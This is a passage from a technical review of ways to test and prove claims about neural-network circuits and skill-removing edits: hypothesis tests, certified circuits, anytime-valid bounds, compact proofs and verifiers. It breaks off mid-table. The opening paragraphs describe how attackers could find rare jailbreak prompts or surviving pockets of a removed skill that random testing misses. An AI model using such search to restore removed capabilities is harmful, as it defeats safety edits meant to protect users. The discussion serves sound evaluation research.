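The tester can say with 95% confidence that the skill survives on at most 1.5 millionths of the domain, because with any larger share, at least one hit would have been more than 95% likely. In general, $n$ misses bound the share at about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a billion would take three billion draws. No number of misses brings the bound to zero, and in these networks the solver had already shown that the true share was not zero.

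Whether such a small share matters depends on who chooses the inputs. At 1.5 in a million, the skill would appear up to 150 times a day in a service that received 100 million random inputs daily. But users don't choose inputs uniformly at random, and a share measured under one distribution doesn't carry over to another. A jailbreak prompt may be so strange that it would almost never appear in a sample of ordinary prompts, yet once someone finds it, anyone can copy it.

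An attacker who can only query the model would have as much trouble finding an isolated tent as the tester does, since the output around it is flat and nearby queries don't help locate it. An attacker with the weights could run the solver. Pockets in a language model may also be easier to find than a tent, if the model becomes slightly more likely to comply as a prompt gets closer to one that works. An attacker could then search by following that trend, which random sampling doesn't use.

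### Testing six published circuits

A sample of prompts can also provide evidence about a circuit, if researchers state in advance what would count against it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about half the time (between 40% and 60%).
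- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the score of the remaining model should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a useless edge. To obtain edges that were probably useless, the researchers added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per circuit. A real edge counted as unnecessary if the data ruled out that its removal mattered more than 90% of these removals.

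The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Both come from very small transformers. The circuits for indirect objects and for "greater than" (completing a date range with a later year) come from GPT-2 small.

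| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of a token | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater than | fail | fail | fail |

Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence for a circuit than it looks, because each test assumes the circuit is good and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would pass a bad circuit.

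Failing the equivalence test can also mislead, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the full model would fail, while one that scored far higher on half the prompts and far lower on the rest would pass.

The circuits did better in comparisons with random subgraphs of the same model. The circuits for indirect objects and "greater than" were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges from the "greater than" circuit, and about a fifth from the circuit for indirect objects, without reducing faithfulness.

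In one experiment on GPT-2, replacing activations with ones from a corrupted prompt hurt performance on two tasks less when done throughout the model than when done only in the circuit. Setting activations to zero did not produce this pattern. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless other kinds of ablation give similar results.

### Stability when the examples change

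Those tests take the circuit as given, but swapping a few example prompts may change which circuit a search returns, leaving it unclear which one to test. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem with a procedure that works with any search method. The procedure deletes each example independently with probability $p$, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the search selects it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%, and is certified as outside the circuit if the search rejects it with a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and leaves the component out.

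The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions discard every changed example, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before. The probability of selecting a component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. If it started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$. Solving for $r$ gives the number of changes that the guarantee covers:

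$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, which Anani and colleagues used for image classifiers, $r$ is 1. With $p = 0.99$, the highest value they used for GPT-2 small, $r$ is 59. The certificate has a confidence level of 99.9%. It combines a proof with measurements, because the 1,000 runs only estimate the selection probabilities.

The proof by Anani and colleagues shows that after any $r$ edits to the dataset, a majority of runs would still select each certified component. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged. A component's selection probability could fall from 96% to 60% and a majority of runs would still select it, but repeating the procedure on the edited data with the 95% threshold would leave it out. A component that narrowly missed the threshold before could also enter the circuit.

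The largest radius comes from randomly deleting 99% of the prompts in each run. Each language task had only 100 prompts, so a run keeps one on average, and more than a third of the runs would keep none. The result is insensitive to 59 changes partly because each run uses so little of the data.

In GPT-2 small, the procedure made circuits smaller without reducing their accuracy. With EAP-IG as the search method, it needed 12.9% of the model's edges to identify every indirect object correctly, compared with 30% for EAP-IG alone. For "greater than", the figures were 1% and 4%. However, the researchers tried nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p$ and reported the best one for each task, an advantage EAP-IG alone did not have.

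The results for images look stronger but are harder to interpret. For each of 100 classes, Anani and colleagues kept only the circuit's channels in the classifier ResNet-101 and counted how many images of that class the reduced model still labelled correctly. Certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy with about a third of the channels, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, which kept 70% of the channels. A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse than the strict threshold, so the improvement did not come only from averaging.

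But the test images for each circuit all belonged to its own class, so a network that labelled everything "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. In another test, certified circuits labelled only about 1% of images from other classes correctly. The researchers treat this as a sign that the circuits are specific to their class, but the same result could occur if each circuit had become biased towards one answer. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits weren't reproducing the full network's behaviour on those images.

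A circuit can also be stable without being correct, since a search that ignored its examples would always return the same circuit. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani studied shared most of their parts across tasks, so they might well be certified without being specific to any task. The guarantee also doesn't cover other choices in the search. *CIRCUS* notes that changing the pruning threshold alone produces a different circuit, and keeps only the edges that remain at every threshold it tries.

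### Bounds that survive repeated looks

Once a circuit is fixed, researchers usually report its average score, such as the share of the model's behaviour that patching the circuit restores. They may check this average as results come in and stop when it looks convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides error bounds that remain valid even when researchers do this. The researcher must first declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The bounds apply to the average score over those distributions.

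If the researcher fixes the number of samples $n$ in advance and looks only once, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the measured average. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For $n = 1{,}000$ and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this is ±0.043.

A researcher who looks after every sample gets a new chance each time to be misled by a lucky streak. Asiaee therefore divides the permitted error among all the possible looks, giving look number $n$ the share

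$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. At $n = 1{,}000$ the share is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, and substituting it for $\delta$ in the formula above gives ±0.095. Being able to check the results at any time thus makes the interval 2.2 times as wide. With a measured average of 0.96, the fixed-sample interval supports a claim of at least 0.917, while the wider one supports only 0.865. Narrowing the wider interval to ±0.043 would take about 5,800 samples.

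A second construction recovers most of this loss when the scores vary little. It treats each candidate value $m$ for the true average as the basis of a betting game. The player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$, so that after $n$ scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$ the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\bigr),$$

where the player chooses each stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the researcher can therefore reject any $m$ for which the capital has reached 20.

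Suppose every score is 1 and the stake is 0.5, the largest Asiaee allows. Against $m = 0.9$, each score multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 scores. In the experiments, it took 64 samples to establish at least 90% agreement between a network and an exact copy of it, compared with 889 under the wider Hoeffding bounds.

Asiaee tested the method on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads that identify indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Patching these heads from a clean prompt into a corrupted one restored an average of 95.9% to 97.2% of the clean behaviour. With betting, it took 102 samples to establish that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90%, and 110 for a three-head circuit. Hoeffding bounds needed 1,875 samples to establish this for the larger circuit and failed to do so for the smaller one within 2,000. Since the two circuits needed almost the same number of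 samples with betting, the bound gives little reason to think that the larger one is the more complete mechanism.

The result can depend heavily on the declared distribution of interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256, then swapped some of the units' values between two images in both the original and the reduced network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 samples established agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures are accurate, so a certificate is nearly meaningless unless it states the distribution.

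The method also lets researchers steer later samples towards suspected failures. Part of the sampling always follows the declared distribution, and researchers weight each result to correct for how much more or less often the steered sampler draws that intervention than the declared distribution would. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility theorem does not cover this random, adaptive testing. Steering did not save samples when the goal was to establish good performance. For one borderline claim, a sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 3,800 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 1,217.

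Because of the weights, the method still estimates an average even when the sampling is steered. Suppose a sampler searched over possible changes to a model's activations and found a pocket where the removed skill survives, like those in the trained networks. Even if it sampled that pocket a thousand times, each failure would get almost no weight, because the declared distribution so rarely reaches the pocket. The researcher could then correctly certify that the edit works in at least 99.99% of cases, despite having found an example in which it fails.

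## Proofs about circuits and models that have not been edited

A proof can cover inputs that sampling misses because it is derived from the model's weights. The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, but this is practical only when there are few inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shortens such proofs by using knowledge of how the model works. If a network is known to treat two inputs alike, for example, running it on one of them is enough.

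Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's accuracy. The argument and a record of the program's run on one model's weights together prove a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The record grows with the amount of computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations. If an explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the bound must allow for the worst effect that part could have on accuracy. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, a higher bound or both.

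### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues used a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4, as their test case. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP block. On average, the models got 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

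The head's weights divide into two circuits. The QK circuit sets how much attention the last position gives to each of the four numbers, and the OV circuit sets what the head outputs for each number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. In the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and each 49 about 16%. The OV circuit mostly copies these numbers, so 50 gets the highest logit. A direct path also carries the last number to the output, but it has little effect.

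The first shortcut works because attention computes a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and 12 and 31 are possible distractions. A mixture of distractions can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. So if the model is right whenever 12 is the only distraction and whenever 31 is, it is also right on the original sequence. The proof then needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other number at a time. It also assumes the least favourable order instead of checking every order. This reduces the computation about four-million-fold, and the guaranteed accuracy is still 95.3% on average. The proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

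A faster proof can't consider all three numbers together. It uses the finding that numbers far enough below the largest get almost no attention, which lets it group them and assume the worst case for the whole group. It also bounds the head and the direct path separately. On its own, this approach gives a guarantee of only 34.9%, partly because separate bounds can assign two different values to the same quantity. The ranges in the earlier two-neuron example were too wide for the same reason.

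A simple rearrangement recovers much of the loss. Suppose the proof needs the lowest value of $f + g$, where

$$f = -10y, \qquad g = 10y + z,$$

In this example, $f = -10y$ and $g = 10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −0.1 or 0.1. The terms in $y$ cancel in $f + g$, so the true minimum is −0.1. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately gives −10.1, because it sets $y$ to 1 in $f$ and to 0 in $g$. Moving the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $10y$, into the first term fixes this. The first term is then always 0, the second is $z$, and the separate minima add up to −0.1. In the Max-of-K proofs, this raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

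| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time (cubic) | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time, with the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without it | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: running the model on every sequence, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the faster proof. Shorter proofs generally relied on a more detailed explanation and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models whose weights matched the explanation more closely.

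### Errors with no structure

The matrix for the QK circuit is very close to rank one, the simple form that many edits take. Its strongest pattern, which tracks the size of each number, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof can replace the matrix with this pattern with little error. But the QK matrix is a product of the embeddings and the head's query and key matrices, and a shorter proof would avoid the time it takes to multiply them.

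Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying them. Each simplification leaves a small residue, and the proof must allow for the residues to combine in the worst possible way. The resulting upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial. They call such residues structureless, because nobody has found a pattern in them that would rule out the worst case.

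Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 1, and 10,000 residues can each change the lead by up to 0.001. If they all push the same way, they could change it by 10, so the proof fails. If each pushes up or down at random, their total is typically about $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, and the right answer almost certainly keeps its lead. The real network may behave like the second case, but proving it might require adding up the residues for each input, which is the long calculation that the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short description of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers.

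### Proofs as a test of explanations

These bounds are weak guarantees of average accuracy. The cubic proof allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. A tester who ran 3,000 random sequences and saw at most five errors could say with 95% confidence that the accuracy was above 99.5%, without understanding the model. However, the proof holds with certainty, and it identifies sequences on which the model must be right.

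The proofs may be more useful as a measure of understanding. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross said the project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and became a way to score explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method for this purpose because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same kind of network. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and predict the result of doing one after the other. One earlier team had said that such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. Another had said that neurons sort the rearrangements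 into families called cosets and use these to rule out wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues found further structure that connects the two accounts. Each neuron's weights come from a pair of vectors in a small set, and every rearrangement shuffles the vectors within that set. If a network has neurons for every pair, its score for a candidate answer depends only on how that candidate differs from the correct one. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 possible inputs, so checking one input is enough.

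Real networks only approximate this pattern, so the proof proceeds in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network.
3. For each input, bound how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

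The explanation guides the calculation, but the result is a valid lower bound even if the explanation is wrong. The new explanation gave a guarantee close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. The explanation based on cosets gave 0% for all 100 networks.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the new explanation, for instance because neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee among the other 55 was 91.7%. Ordinary interventions had been less able to distinguish between the explanations. The researchers repeated the interventions that an earlier team had used to support the coset account on a network for which that account could not be right, and the results again appeared to support it.

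A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful one is in its favour. The coset account's observations about individual neurons are correct, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for it may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Someone who favoured that account might write a better proof.

### MLP blocks and deeper networks

The Max-of-K models have no MLP block, which is the hardest part of a small transformer to summarise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 59. They found that the neurons together approximate an integral,

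$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

where $c$ is a candidate answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59. Each neuron contributes one value of $\phi$ and acts like one rectangle under the curve.

Yip and colleagues bounded the error of this approximation using the fact that the slope of the curve they analysed never exceeds 2. Within each rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples it. The computation needed to add up these limits grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of inputs. The limits were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The limits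 are informative, but they cover only the part of the calculation that comes from splitting each ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, and they don't prove that the model adds correctly.

In all these studies, people wrote the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to applying the method more widely and sets out a recipe that works without a hand-written explanation. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many layers with one list of features. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the distance between the model's activations after layer $l$ and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

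$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and $\eta_l$ is the new error that arises there. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers would be about 41.

In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. One source of error is that the proof treats one feature as dominant at each neuron, although several can affect it. A training penalty raised the dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the benefit of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

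AI systems might also write the proofs. A list of open problems in slides from the Topos Institute (2024) includes automatic formalisation of proofs and mentions AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. It also includes the problem that errors grow exponentially with the number of layers, which would remain whoever wrote the proof. The crosscoder recipe needs no human-written explanation, but it still could not give a useful bound for a whole model.

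### Putting the circuit and the model in one network

Compact proofs concern the accuracy of a whole model. Proving that a circuit is faithful to its model requires comparing two networks, but verification tools normally take one. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a combined network that contains the full model and a copy of the circuit, both given the same input. In the copy, the components outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero. A verifier then tries to prove that the two sets of outputs differ by no more than a tolerance $\delta$ for every input in a continuous region.

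In the two-neuron network from earlier, the full model computes $y = h_1 - h_2$, with $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. If the circuit consists of $h_1$ alone and $h_2$ is set to zero, the circuit outputs $x$, which exceeds the full model's output by the original value of $h_2$. This difference is zero for every $x$ up to 0.5, at most 0.2 for $x$ up to 0.6, and reaches 1 at $x = 1$. Whether the circuit is faithful therefore depends on the region and the tolerance.

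Hadad and colleagues give the two halves of the combined network separate inputs to check that a circuit does not depend on one choice of values for the removed parts. The circuit receives a fixed input $x$, while the full model receives an input $z$ that can vary over a region. The model's activations on $z$ replace the activations missing from the circuit. In the example, the model outputs 0.4 when $x = 0.4$. With zero in place of $h_2$, the circuit also outputs 0.4. But as $z$ ranges from 0 to 1, so does the replacement for $h_2$, and the circuit's output can fall to −0.6.

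Their basic search is greedy. It starts with the whole model, tries to remove each component in turn, and keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement. An ordinary search does the same but checks the requirement on sampled inputs. The researchers ran both searches on small image networks, using $\alpha$-$\beta$-CROWN, a leading verifier that builds on CROWN. For each of 100 batches of images, they looked for a circuit that matched the model in a small region around those images.

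| Images | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits faithful throughout the region | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

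The proved circuits were all faithful throughout the region, because the search removes a component only after proving that the circuit stays faithful without it. This guarantee required only 2% to 26% more components. The main drawback was the extra time, since the sampled searches took less than a third of a second on average. Results were similar for replaced activations. Circuits tested only with zeros or averages met the requirement across the region in 33% to 63% of cases, and the proved circuits were about the same size.

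A greedy search can stop at a circuit that still contains a removable group of components. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also give conditions that guarantee this property, one of which is that the region for the replaced activations contains the region for the inputs.

To find out how close a circuit is to the smallest possible size, they look for groups of components where every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group. If $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{3, 4\}$ are two such groups, every faithful circuit has at least two components. In some runs, the greedy circuit's size matched this kind of lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have met the requirement.

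### Features in language models

Researchers often describe a language model's circuits in terms of features from a replacement network, which is easier to read than the original. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream from a short list of active features, and a transcoder imitates an MLP block in the same way. If the replacement is inaccurate, a circuit of its features may not describe the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same idea of a combined network to this problem. They use a verifier to bound how much the replacement can differ from the original computation at each layer when someone rewords the input.

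They found substantial gaps in every layer of GPT-2. At layer 1, they could typically prove that no entry of the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by 1 or more, but rewording the text changed the model's residual stream by similar amounts. The gaps grew in later layers. The largest errors they found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%.

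The list of active features remained unstable even after retraining. Only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 when the text was reworded. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

These proofs cover regions of activations one layer at a time. Verifiers can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff define a new region at each layer from the activations that reworded inputs produce there. The proof holds for those activations and for mixtures of them. It does not cover every activation that the original region of word embeddings could produce, or every text someone might type.

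### How hard it is to find a circuit

Searching for a circuit is hard even when checking one is easy, so faster verifiers would not remove all the difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this problem for networks made of MLP layers. In one version, the task is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single input when every other neuron is set to zero. Checking a candidate takes one run, but 1,000 neurons have $2^{1000}$ subsets. This search problem is NP-complete, as is the verification problem that solvers face.

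Requiring the circuit to match the model on every possible input makes the task harder, because checking even one candidate means proving that it agrees with the model on all of them, which is itself a hard verification problem. The task is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of limited size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
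| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the faithful circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a faithful circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Unknown |

The third task matters for removing a behaviour despite possible bypasses, because ablating such a set breaks every circuit that can produce the behaviour on its own. The fourth would show how many competing explanations a network allows. Limiting a network's depth does not make these tasks easy in general. Adolfi and colleagues also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest size, unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false.

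The last task is quick because it requires much less. If neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full network gives the right output and the empty network does not. A search that repeatedly halves the range can find such a removal among 1,000 neurons with about ten checks. The resulting circuit contains one essential neuron but may have many superfluous ones. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search methods are suited to finding circuits of this kind, which would help explain why published circuits are often not minimal.

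Some narrower questions remain manageable. If a researcher suspects that some neurons in a group of 20 are backups for each other, there are only about a million subsets to ablate on a given input, however large the rest of the model is.

All these hardness results concern worst-case networks, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that they are not. But Hadad and colleagues did find provably smallest circuits in some small trained networks.

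### Whether worst-case proof is the right standard

One could object that worst-case proof is the wrong standard for large models. A large model will always have unexplained parts, and a proof must assume that they combine in the most harmful way. The proof may therefore give no useful guarantee even for a model that works well, and this failure would mostly reflect the limits of the proof method.

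Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with heuristic guarantees about typical behaviour. They cite work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the "presumption of independence", which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. If the 10,000 residues above were treated this way, their typical total would be 0.1, so an error large enough to cancel a lead of 1 would be ten standard deviations from the average. Such an estimate comes from the weights, so it could reveal risks on inputs that no tester had sampled. Hadad and colleagues also propose probabilistic and statistical guarantees as a next step for circuits.

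However, the weights of a trained network are fixed numbers that training adjusted together, so their errors may not be independent. If 1,000 of the 10,000 residues pushed the same way on some unusual input, they could erase the lead by themselves. Other people could re-run a heuristic calculation, but the certificate would still depend on an assumption of independence that a proof would have to justify. Probabilistic methods also don't make circuits easy to find, because the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues cover even algorithms that only have to succeed with high probability, or on all but a few networks.

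A few rare inputs on which the errors reinforce each other have little effect on an estimate of average accuracy, but even one could disprove a claim that no prompt can bring back a removed skill.

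## Proofs that an edit removes one skill and keeps another

Uddin and colleagues prove claims about edited models, including that an edit works on every input in a continuous region. Their simplest network has two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, each between 0 and 1, and one output for each of two skills. Skill A should give a positive output when $x_0$ is above 0.5, and skill B when $x_1$ is above 0.5. The edit switches off the neurons responsible for skill A. A solver then checks both outputs across whole ranges of inputs.

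### Removal, preservation and the certified radius

Removal, as defined earlier, means that the edited network's output for skill A, $g_A$, is never positive in the region where the skill used to fire. Preservation requires two claims about the output for skill B, $g_B$:

- **Firing:** $g_B(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in a region where skill B should fire.
- **Silence:** $g_B(x) \le 0$ for every $x$ in a region where skill B should not fire.

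Without the claim about silence, an edit that made skill B fire on every input would pass.

Uddin and colleagues then measure how far each region can grow before its claim fails. Each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every input. Inflating the box by $\varepsilon$ moves every limit outwards by $\varepsilon$, stopping at the edge of the allowed inputs. The certified radius $\varepsilon^*$ is how far the box can be inflated before the claim fails.

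A claim that holds on a box also holds on every smaller box inside it, so bisection can find the radius. Take the network $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ and the claim that $g(x) > 0$ for $x$ between 0 and 0.2. The solver confirms the claim at $\varepsilon = 0$ and refutes it at $\varepsilon = 0.8$, where the box covers all inputs from 0 to 1. It then tries the midpoint, 0.4, and refutes the claim there too, so the radius must be below 0.4. It confirms the claim at 0.2, refutes it at 0.3, and confirms it at 0.25 and 0.275. After seven queries, the radius must lie between 0.275 and 0.3. In general, if $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest inflation considered, finding the radius to within $\tau$ takes at most

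$$2 + \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\tau} \right\rceil$$

queries. If the solver runs out of time on a query, the program treats the claim as unproved at that size. The reported radius may then be too small, but never too large.

The radius also depends on where the analyst drew the original box. In one of the two-input networks, the box for skill B starts at $x_1 = 0.6$. The correct answer changes at 0.5, so even a perfect network could not have a radius above 0.1. The edited network's radius was 0.0961, which extends the box almost exactly to the network's own decision boundary. If the box had started at 0.7, the same network would have had a radius of about 0.196. Radii are therefore most useful for comparing the same claim before and after an edit.

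### Covering every text in one query

The largest model that Uddin and colleagues edited and verified with the exact solver is a tiny transformer that uses threshold gates instead of softmax. It has one block with two attention heads, uses vectors of 8 numbers and takes texts of 6 tokens. Skill A depends on the quotation marks in the text. Like all the skills in the study, it follows a rule that a program can check, but real harms usually don't follow such a rule.

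A greedy search found a circuit for skill A of one attention head and three MLP neurons. Ablating only the attention heads or only the MLP block did not remove skill A, so the edit had to ablate parts of both.

To prove that this ablation works on every text, the solver must allow any token at any position. The direct method gives each possible token at each position a yes-or-no variable. That produces so many combinations that the solver ran out of time at every model size tried. Uddin and colleagues instead let each position hold a blend of tokens. If $E_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the vector at position $i$ is

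$$e_i = \sum_t w_{i,t}\,E_t + \delta_i, \qquad w_{i,t} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t w_{i,t} = 1,$$

where $\delta_i$ is noise of at most $\varepsilon$ in each number. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives an ordinary token, so this larger region contains every text. It also contains inputs that nobody could type, such as 30% of an opening quotation mark mixed with 70% of a closing one. If nothing in the region violates the claim, no text does. But if the solver finds a violation, it may be one of these impossible blends, and the query then settles nothing about real texts.

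The proof succeeded for this model. Skill A is gone on every six-token text, even with noise of up to 0.0156. Skill B still works on every such text, but the amount of noise it provably tolerates fell by almost two thirds, from 0.0344 before the edit to 0.0125. Some of this drop may come from the impossible blends, because each radius is only a lower limit for real texts.

A second transformer contains two separate modular adders, each of which adds two numbers from 0 to 4 and gives the remainder after division by 5. Running all $5^4 = 625$ possible inputs would be enough to check the model without noise. The solver extended the result to noisy embeddings, showing that the edit still removes one adder at noise levels up to at least 0.05 and still preserves the other up to at least 0.002.

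### A standard transformer

Uddin and colleagues had to use CROWN instead of the exact solver for a standard two-layer transformer with softmax, LayerNorm, four heads per layer and vectors of 64 numbers. They first ran CROWN on a two-input network that the exact solver could also handle, and the two methods gave the same radii. This was a useful check on the program, but it doesn't show how loose CROWN's bounds are on the transformer.

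LayerNorm is probably one reason the bounds are loose. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ from each number $x_i$ in a vector and divides the result by the standard deviation, which depends on the squares $(x_i - \mu)^2$. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains that when the range of $x_i - \mu$ includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. If this happens for many of the numbers, the proof must allow for a standard deviation close to zero, and dividing by it can make the outputs very large. Removing the division from LayerNorm made the proven bounds significantly tighter. Uddin and colleagues kept the division, so their result applies to a standard architecture.

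The proof of removal holds up to a noise level of 0.0091, and an attack first succeeded at 0.03. The proofs of the two preservation claims hold up to 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks first succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1, respectively.

| Edited model | Method | Removal radius | Preservation radius (before the edit) |
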